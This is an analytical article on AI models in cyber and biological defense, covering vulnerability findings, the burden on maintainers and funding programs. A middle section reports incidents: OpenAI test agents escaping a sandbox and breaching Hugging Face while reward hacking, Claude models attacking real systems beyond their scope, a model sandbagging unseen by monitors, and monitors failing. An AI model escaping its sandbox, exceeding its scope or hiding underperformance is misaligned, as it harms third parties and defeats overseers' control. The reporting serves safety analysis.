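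VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% rate of valid findings, given how many entries Anthropic has withdrawn or marked as duplicates. KIberblick points out that the rate covers only findings that outside firms checked, and that Anthropic's definition counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the model describes a real problem, not how often a maintainer needs the report. It also may not hold for the 83% of findings that the firms haven't checked, because they prioritize those that look most serious.

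The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's glossary defines as bugs that match another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's Garrity takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them, but the glossary's definition doesn't support that reading. The duplicates were still a nuisance for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of them. Other people do sometimes find flaws before Anthropic reports them. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

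Attackers exploited only two of the flaws, but this is weak evidence that early access led to fixes. They may have ignored the other 440 because those flaws were useless to them, as VulnCheck implies, or because users had patched in time. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare this set with flaws of similar severity that other researchers found in similar software.

KIberblick agrees with VulnCheck that much of the burden has fallen on maintainers. Its publisher runs an AI search for open-source flaws that has reported 120 findings in 15 projects. The publisher says 80% of them now have fixes, which KIberblick credits to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it. This self-reported result comes from a tiny program, but it fits the idea that maintainers respond better to fewer, more carefully checked reports. Anthropic had not responded to a request for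 comment on VulnCheck's analysis when Infosecurity Magazine covered the dispute (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

### What partners found in their own code

The numbers are much larger for software that Project Glasswing's partners own. The Hacker News reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. Anthropic's open-source scanning had produced 5,500 through October. The project figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. However, partners may not have fixed all the flaws they found and verified.

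Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser is better evidence that early access leads to fixes. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in two weeks. Some of the twelvefold increase may come from a longer or broader search rather than the better model. Mozilla could fix what it found because it owns the code, employs people who can change it and can send updates directly to users.

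Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic, which relayed these results, doesn't say how many of the bugs Cloudflare fixed. It reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its patch releases to keep growing for some time.

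Companies also fixed many flaws in their own code without early access. In about three weeks in May, they used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities through Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer. The two groups of flaws may also differ in difficulty and severity.

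Outsiders can check very little of what partners say. They can't see how each partner verified its flaws, whether two partners counted the same flaw in shared code, or how many flaws are still open. The open-source ledger is easier to check. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details, and releases the details after the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding. Partners could do the same for their own products without helping attackers before the details are released, though many would probably rather not reveal old flaws.

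### The work that falls on maintainers

Even accurate reports can overwhelm a small team like the one Daniel Stenberg leads at curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. In May, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which set off a wider community search. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reported 22 issues after a week with the code. Stenberg's June 12 update says that curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. Later that month curl fixed 18 flaws in one release, its highest number ever according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, and none was worse than medium severity.

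The search eventually found a high-severity flaw, only the third that curl had published since 2021. Stenberg (2026) announced a fix for it in October, along with fixes for 21 less severe ones.

By then the team was struggling. About ten reports were arriving a day, and Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, describes spending most of a week sorting, fixing and dismissing them. The reports were mostly accurate and often came with a working demonstration of the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says the invented flaws that AI tools used to produce have practically disappeared since the spring. But each report ran to hundreds of lines, and AI was bad at judging whether a bug was a vulnerability and how serious it was. Stenberg notes that human reporters have trouble with this too.

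Curl can't simply ignore minor reports. Its users depend on it to fix real flaws, and if it refuses to list a real vulnerability, someone else can get it listed through the CVE program's appeals process. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that models produce strange combinations of settings that no real program would use, and that each one can still create work for curl and its users.

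Inflated severity ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. In September, Garrity compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same Anthropic findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's own figures from May, reviewers found that only 62% of the supposedly serious flaws they checked were serious.

On October 26, curl's overloaded maintainers began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Over 90% of recent submissions fall below high severity. More people can now help judge reports and write fixes, but attackers can read the reports before a fix exists. Stenberg regrets this but sees no alternative. A minor curl flaw found with a restricted model therefore becomes public as soon as someone reports it, which gives up part of the head start that early access was supposed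 to provide.

In October, Anthropic responded to its own shortage of reviewers by launching OSS Scanner, whose reports reach participating projects without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports. Curl joined, and on November 5 it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

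| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

VulnCheck used an interim count, in which curl had confirmed six of 34 reports as vulnerabilities and rejected 19. In the final tally, curl confirmed just 11% as vulnerabilities, a lower share than in the interim count, but 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Curl had also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Severity ratings were not the main problem this time, because Anthropic had rated 44 of the flaws low and one medium. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they use the word "vulnerability" far too readily. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open.

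Some maintainers asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down its reporting of flaws. The request is reasonable, but attackers can still find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. Reporting the worst flaws first would reduce the danger if the severity ratings are right.

Money could help if it pays for people's time. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). The grants will support patching in widely used projects, ways to automate scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But credits pay for model use, and curl already has more AI-generated reports than it can handle. Anthropic's smaller cash donations in April are closer to what such a project needs, because cash can pay maintainers.

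### Patches written by AI

Curl had mixed results with patches written by models, an obvious remedy if models find flaws faster than people can fix them. Several of the 45 reports came with a suggested patch, and Stenberg found some of these almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. In the report that was completely wrong, Anthropic's model proposed replacing safe code with the vulnerability it had reported.

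Failure rates for AI-written code are hard to apply to patches. The Hacker News cites a finding by the security company Veracode that roughly 44% of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. Both figures cover AI-written code in general, while a patch is usually a small change to existing code, which a maintainer can test by rerunning the demonstration exploit.

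A patch that passes that test may block the one exploit but leave a similar flaw nearby, or it may break something else. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes a security fix, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches it for omissions and related mistakes. The most useful failure rates would be the share of AI-written patches that maintainers have to rewrite before accepting and the share they later have to extend or reverse.

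Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a person in charge of the final step. TNW reports that a human has to approve every patch from the Mythos-based scanner that Anthropic opened to enterprise customers in August. In OpenAI's design for a "Defense Factory", AI agents find and validate flaws and prepare tested fixes, which then go to review. Human review is sensible while models still make mistakes like the one in curl, but it means that AI can't remove the shortage of qualified reviewers.

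AI can make that shortage worse. Curl received a steeply rising number of code changes written with AI, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors didn't understand what they were submitting. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

### Defenders with nobody to run a model

Anthropic doesn't claim that users have widely installed the dashboard's 629 patches. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's found patching typically takes three months, even when attackers are already using the flaw.

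The delay can be hard to avoid for a hospital, water utility or town government. Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) accept that restricting a model gives defenders time, but their central argument in *Beyond Glasswing*, published by Lawfare, is that defenders will waste it unless someone builds their capacity to act. They don't expect the market to do this, because small utilities and hospitals are a fragmented group of customers with little money. They want a government-backed effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

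The effort would start either by working through security and cloud companies that already serve many customers, or with the places where an attack would do the most harm, such as water and power. Developers, operators and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools for those places and test them on simulated systems. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, already has a similar program for hospitals. It is spending more than $40 million on tools to detect and patch flaws, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test them. Finally, Ee and Kraprayoon would pay engineers to work inside organizations that can't install the tools alone.

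The repair figures support the main claim. Patches came fastest at companies that had the staff and authority to change their own code, even when they used a weaker model. The vaccine comparison is less convincing, because a hospital has to install updates every month for as long as it uses computers, while a vaccinated person needs no engineer to keep the vaccine working. This work requires a permanent budget, and an emergency program could leave behind tools that nobody maintains.

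Timing is also a problem. Ee and Kraprayoon assumed that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight months, and attackers had something comparable to Mythos Preview in four to seven months. A new tool for water plants that needs laboratory tests and staged trials could easily take longer than that. CSIS found that the strongest results from AI-enabled defense still came from pilots or controlled settings. Working through existing security vendors is probably the only part of the plan fast enough for a single head start, while the tools and engineers would help with later models. Defenders can already take the basic measures that would have stopped most recent AI-assisted attacks.

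OpenAI has committed far more money to a similar idea. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the $1 billion commitment it announced on September 3 as help for organizations with limited security resources. The program gives priority to operators of essential services, including water systems and electric grids, and to local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It starts in the United States, and OpenAI wants recipients to use up the money within six months.

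It is unclear how much of this will reach organizations without security staff. In one place, OpenAI describes the $1 billion as covering subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships. In another, it describes the money as subsidized access alone, which would do little for such organizations. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also warns that applying doesn't guarantee funding, access to a model or any particular timeline.

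The most promising part is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares warnings with thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools, and helps them respond to break-ins. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get access, training and hands-on help to confirm weaknesses and coordinate repairs. OpenAI had offered similar support on a small scale after attacks on US water systems, with up to $1 million in credits plus technical assistance. It says teams used the support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running, but doesn't say how many weaknesses they fixed.

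OpenAI's six-month goal also measures the wrong thing. A utility that scans the same code every week uses more credits than one that scans it once and spends the rest of the month fixing what it found. OpenAI could instead report how many serious weaknesses each group of recipients had fixed, and how long that took.

### What would show fewer successful attacks

A complete count of installed patches would not show whether early access had prevented any attacks, and nobody has the records to determine this for the United States as a whole. CSIS wants the government and companies to design a national system for tracking breaches. CISA would lead the design, and a federally funded research center would later take over the routine work. The system would need to record how the attacker got in for each successful attack, because a break-in through a stolen password isn't evidence about Project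 Glasswing. If the attacker used a flaw that a partner had already patched, either the fix came too late or the victim hadn't installed it.

The total number of attacks isn't enough to show whether early access works. Attackers have better models each month, so attacks could increase even if early access prevented many of them. Better monitoring also reveals break-ins that organizations would once have missed, which makes the best-defended ones look worse at first. A better test is to compare similar organizations, or similar pieces of software, that got help at different times.

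Researchers could use the dates in Anthropic's ledger to check whether attackers exploited each flaw before a patch existed, after the patch but before most users had installed it, or not at all. They could then compare the results with those for flaws in similar programs that nobody had searched early. Scans of the internet could show what share of exposed machines still ran the vulnerable version after 30 or 90 days. These measures would miss undetected spying, but they could show whether patches reached users before attackers did.

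When more eligible hospitals and utilities apply to a program than it has places for, OpenAI could choose among them by lottery. The organizations left waiting would be a fair comparison group. Researchers could follow both groups for a year and compare successful break-ins, days of lost service and the share of serious weaknesses each group fixed within a month.

The groups would have to be large, because successful attacks on any one organization are fairly rare. If 5% of small utilities suffer one each year and the program cuts that by a third, a trial with 1,000 utilities in each group would expect about 50 attacks in the group without the program and 33 in the group with it. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. With 2,000 utilities in each group, a one-third reduction would be unlikely to arise by chance. MS-ISAC has thousands of members, so a trial of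 that size might be possible if OpenAI's pilot expands.

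## Whether the models can be trusted with defensive work

Anyone counting prevented attacks would also have to subtract any damage that defenders' own models do. Suppose a hospital asks a model to test its patient records system, and the model breaks into a supplier's network during the test. The hospital's security team meant no harm, so checking the team's identity would not have prevented the break-in.

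The case for early access depends on the model being intent-aligned, or at least doing what the defender wants in practice. Early access makes that assumption less safe because early users get the newest models, whose faults people have had the least time to discover. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing's partners in June, and on July 24 it discovered that the model had gotten into a real security company's systems during a test.

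Defenders also often get the model with fewer safeguards. A filter that blocks a criminal's request for an attack can also stop a model from carrying one out unasked. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The Glasswing partners had Mythos 5 without those classifiers and could connect it to their own systems.

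Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but penetration testers do give Claude that instruction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

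Some of the agents, which were copies of the models working on their own, searched for the answers online instead. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out of the sandbox through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers and used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they gained administrator control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code. The agents also left messages for one another, so one could use what another had found.

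OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. The pattern of cheating supports this explanation. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The longer agents worked, the more likely they also were to probe the sandbox.

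Training had encouraged this behavior. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and had sometimes unintentionally rewarded it for cheating or for exploiting its surroundings. Cheating and exploitation both became more common as training went on. Models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

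A model that misbehaves to cheat on a task is less alarming than a hostile one, but defenders can easily create the conditions that lead to cheating. If a security team asks a model to break into a well-protected server, the task may be impossible because the server may have no usable flaw. A persistent model might then try to break into a neighboring system.

OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A hospital or town government would probably not have noticed sooner.

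The protections in OpenAI's products might have prevented much of this. In preliminary experiments afterward, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding tool, Codex, cut attacks on out-of-bounds systems more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But a defender who connects a model to their own software instead of using Codex may have neither protection.

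### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The task in each case was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

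| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise |
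| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think the targets were simulated.

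By September, when it disclosed the Opus 4.6 case, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or had tried to conceal what they had done.

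An experiment with Mythos 5 was part of the reason, in which researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

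Opus 4.7 responded better to a similar change. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. This suggests that clear instructions about scope would help with some models.

Clear instructions don't always keep models within scope, though. In one test, the UK's AISI deliberately gave models internet access, told them which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as off limits. OpenAI reports that AISI still identified 19 events beyond the authorized scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during AISI testing, presumably in the same exercise.

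Serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad as these four. But most of those transcripts probably came from tasks in which the model could not reach any outside system. The rate could be much higher when defenders connect a model to a live network and ask it to attack.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on July 25 and began tightening its test environments. It also became more willing to hold back a finished product. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the first Astra model in August because of the model's hacking ability. In September, OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved.

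OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

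Shelving the model is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a commercial cost when a model fails its tests. But OpenAI can't shelve a model over problems that its tests miss. Anthropic's checks before release didn't show how badly Mythos 5 would behave. Monitoring can miss problems too. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A defender whose model held back in this way might think a system was safe because the model had reported no flaws.

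OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber's training to stay within scope by giving the model a difficult assignment and surrounding it with other services that were deliberately easy to break into. An attack on any of those services counted as a violation. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, gives the results:

| Model | Test runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, without safety instructions | 0.07% |
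| GPT-6 Cyber, with safety instructions | 0% |

The violation rate fell almost 80-fold even without the instructions. Still, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day at 0.07% would have about five violations a week. Its actual rate would probably be lower, because OpenAI designed the test to tempt the model. The zero also doesn't rule out violations. After 3,000 runs without one, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

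The result for the older model is worrying because some Daybreak Red customers had been able to use it since August. The model was also good at getting past barriers. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for a few Red customers, it also began giving all Red customers access to the older model.

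Anthropic's newer models improved less on the company's own test, which recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on a real network.

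### Does the training carry over?

GPT-6 Cyber's low violation rate on OpenAI's scope test may partly reflect practice on similar problems, and a hospital's network won't look much like the test. Johnson reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI based the scope test on the same incident.

Research at Anthropic gives a reason for caution. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested ways to improve the behavior of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test raised its score on that test but didn't improve its results on separate audits.

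Broader training worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Good behavior can therefore carry over to situations quite different from those in training, at least in experiments.

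Jack Lindsey was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He was describing what often happens, so his account is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training can carry over. A defender should therefore expect GPT-6 Cyber to be less reliable on an unfamiliar network than in OpenAI's test.

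Results from more varied work also suggest smaller gains. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model on which it based GPT-6 Cyber, and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement is far smaller than 80-fold, though the comparison is rough because the models and measures differ. OpenAI also warns that models may recognize when they are being tested, which limits what any of these results can show about real use.

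Outsiders could measure how well the training carries over to new settings by building scope tests that the developer has never seen, such as ones based on hospital networks or industrial controllers. If GPT-6 Cyber's violation rate stayed below 0.1% on those tests, it would have learned something general about staying within scope.

### Waiting or working within limits

One could conclude from this record that defenders should wait for better alignment. Anthropic doesn't ask them to, but it argues that alignment and security have to mature faster than AI capabilities, and it supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier development. A defender might reason similarly about its own network. A model that strays from its task while testing a power company's network could cause the kind of outage the company wanted to prevent, using access the company had given it.

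A short delay may do little harm. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about a month after OpenAI had planned to release the shelved model. If attackers are four to seven months behind, a one-month delay uses up between a seventh and a quarter of defenders' head start. Defenders can also keep using older models while they wait. But waiting until alignment is solved could easily use up the whole head start.

The opposite conclusion is that defenders should use the models now, within strict limits, because attackers won't wait. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and to make them more sophisticated. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also wanted more access after the incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes his call for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

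Attackers can also tolerate badly aligned models more easily. A ransomware gang loses little if its agent breaks into the wrong company, and may profit from it. A hospital testing its own systems can't accept the same behavior from its agent. If both sides have equally unreliable models, the hospital has to use its model more cautiously or not at all. Better alignment would therefore help defenders more than attackers, even if it didn't make the models any better at hacking.

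The incidents suggest what strict limits should include:

- Work on a copy of the code or system, with no route to the internet, whenever possible.
- Block off-limits systems with network controls and separate passwords as well as instructions.
- Limit how long the model works, and let it stop and report that a task is impossible.
- Have a separate system check the model's actions, and require human approval for risky ones.

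The separate system shouldn't rely on the model's own explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably.

These limits are easiest to apply when a model searches source code for flaws, since it can work on an offline copy. For that work, waiting for better alignment would prevent little harm and give up many useful repairs. The argument for waiting is much stronger when a model would test a live hospital or power network by attacking it. A small organization may have no realistic copy to test on and nobody to watch the model, and even OpenAI's sandbox failed.

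Several facts could change this judgment:

| Question | Favors waiting | Favors use within limits |
|---|---|---|
| How often do models leave their scope on defenders' own systems? | Often, as in Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident | Almost never, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Cyber |
| Do outside controls work when a model strays? | Agents keep finding ways around them | Network controls and monitors stop the agents in time |
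| Can older, better-tested models do the work? | They find most of the serious flaws | They miss flaws that attackers' models can find |
| When will attackers have a comparable model? | Not for many months | They already have one, or soon will |

OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to answer the question about defenders' own systems, because they already monitor what vetted users do. They could publish how many sessions involved an attack on a live system, and in how many of those the model went beyond what the user had authorized.

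## Whether the approach works against biological threats

Early access can help quickly in software because a fix costs almost nothing to copy. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, every user can download the fix. Protecting people from a new virus may require a vaccine, which takes longer to develop and distribute.

| Step | Software patch | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | A model can search the code before anyone attacks | Doctors usually notice a new disease after people fall ill |
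| Design | Minutes to weeks | Days for a familiar type of virus, possibly years for an unfamiliar one |
| Testing | Developers rerun the exploit and their usual tests | Researchers run laboratory and animal tests, then trials with thousands of volunteers |
| Approval | The maintainer accepts the change | A regulator reviews the trial results |
| Production | Copies are free | Factories have to make every dose |
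| Delivery | Users install an update | Health workers reach people one at a time, often twice |
| Correcting a mistake | Developers release another patch | Nobody can take back a dose |

### Where the time went in 2020

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was one of the fastest ever developed, so its timeline gives a good idea of which delays remain when money and political will are plentiful.

| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Could AI shorten this step? |
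|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Scientists in China published the virus's genome | | Earlier detection might have brought it forward |
| January 13 | Moderna and US government scientists settled on a design | 2 | Hardly |
| February 7 | Moderna finished the first batch for human trials | 25 | Somewhat, by planning production better |
| March 16 | The first volunteer got a dose | 38 | Partly, by speeding up analysis and paperwork |
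| July 27 | A trial with 30,000 volunteers began | 133 | Partly, by helping to choose doses and trial sites |
| November 16 | Moderna announced that the vaccine worked | 112 | Very little |
| December 18 | The US regulator authorized emergency use | 32 | Partly, by speeding up analysis and paperwork |
| Early August 2021 | Half of Americans had completed a course of some Covid-19 vaccine | About 230 | Very little |

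A model that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days between the genome and the authorization. The human trials took 245 days to show that the vaccine worked. AI can't make a volunteer's immune system respond faster, and a trial has to continue until enough people in the comparison group catch the disease. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* similarly says that many aspects of speeding up drug development have "more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks" than with better science.

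But those two days understate the value of good design. Scientists worked that fast in January 2020 because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses. With an unfamiliar virus, AI might save much more time. It could also help companies avoid testing a weak candidate. CureVac's first Covid-19 vaccine used the same general technology as Moderna's but was only about 48% effective in its 2021 trial. A model that had predicted this could have saved the company a year.

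The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. To do that, researchers would have to do most of the work before an outbreak, such as testing prototype vaccines against each major family of viruses and reserving factory space. A head start in AI would be most useful for this kind of preparation. A head start of four to seven months that began only when people fell ill would not have been long enough to get even Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine authorized.

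### How far a binding protein is from a medicine

The strongest public results so far concern the design step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes laboratory tests of binders, small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to stick to a chosen spot on another protein. Defenders could use a binder to cover the part of a virus that lets it enter human cells, or to detect the virus in a diagnostic test.

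*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a partner laboratory made and tested 322 of the proteins designed with GPT-6.2, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, worked out the proteins' shapes by reasoning and writing code, a task researchers usually leave to specialized biology models. Specialized models still helped supply the sequences and choose which designs to test. This skill could help against a virus, but these tests didn't include one, since all five targets were human proteins.

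Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in tests on 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs by the company's model Claude Mythos 5.1 bound their target, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field. One target came from Nipah, a bat-borne virus that kills a large share of the people it infects. Mythos 5.1's best Nipah binder bound about ten times more tightly than the best competition designs aimed at the same region, though an earlier human entry aimed at a different region was about as good.

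The two companies' hit rates aren't directly comparable, because the targets differed and Anthropic gave its model open-source design tools. But a higher hit rate saves laboratory work. To get ten working binders, a team would need to make about 90 designs at OpenAI's rate and 20 at Anthropic's.

A protein that binds to a virus doesn't necessarily stop it from infecting cells. One that does may still break down too quickly in the body, trigger a harmful immune reaction or fail to reach the lungs. Researchers have to rule out these problems in cells and animals before human trials, and a manufacturer has to learn to make the protein consistently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a new US drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from target discovery to approval. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026)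 reported in April that only a few AI-designed or AI-discovered drugs had reached human trials and that none designed entirely by AI had completed the last phase.

A diagnostic test is a nearer goal because a binder that detects a virus in a sample never enters anyone's body, so it doesn't need years of safety trials. The test maker still has to show that the test gives few wrong results.

AI companies are also moving into laboratory work. Anthropic has set up a biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). An in-house laboratory may shorten the wait between a design and its first test, but it won't shorten human trials.

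### Defenses that improve as fast as software

Some biological defenses avoid most of the delays in the vaccine timeline. Many companies that make custom DNA for laboratories compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Software does the comparison, so a provider can improve it as quickly as any other program.

This has already happened once, through a process much like vulnerability disclosure. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could expose gaps in DNA screening software. They had privately told the software's makers, who released improvements before the report was published. The improvements protected people without requiring them to take any medicine or know about DNA screening.

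Companies that make screening tools are therefore good candidates for early access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity as one of the first organizations in its program. Fourth Eon screens orders by what a sequence would do, not only by its resemblance to a known threat, so it can also catch new designs.

Voluntary screening leaves gaps however good the software is, because DNA companies can choose not to use it. A legal requirement would probably do more than a better model at this point. In June 2026, a group of AI labs asked for mandatory identity checks on people who order synthetic DNA and RNA, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site.

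Disease surveillance can also improve quickly. Health agencies look for outbreaks in hospital records, laboratory results and sewage, and AI could pick out an unusual pattern that a busy analyst would miss. Earlier detection can help a lot because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an agency that detects an outbreak 12 days sooner faces one sixteenth as many cases. Vaccine developers can also start sooner. But these benefits depend on agencies collecting the samples and officials acting on the warnings.

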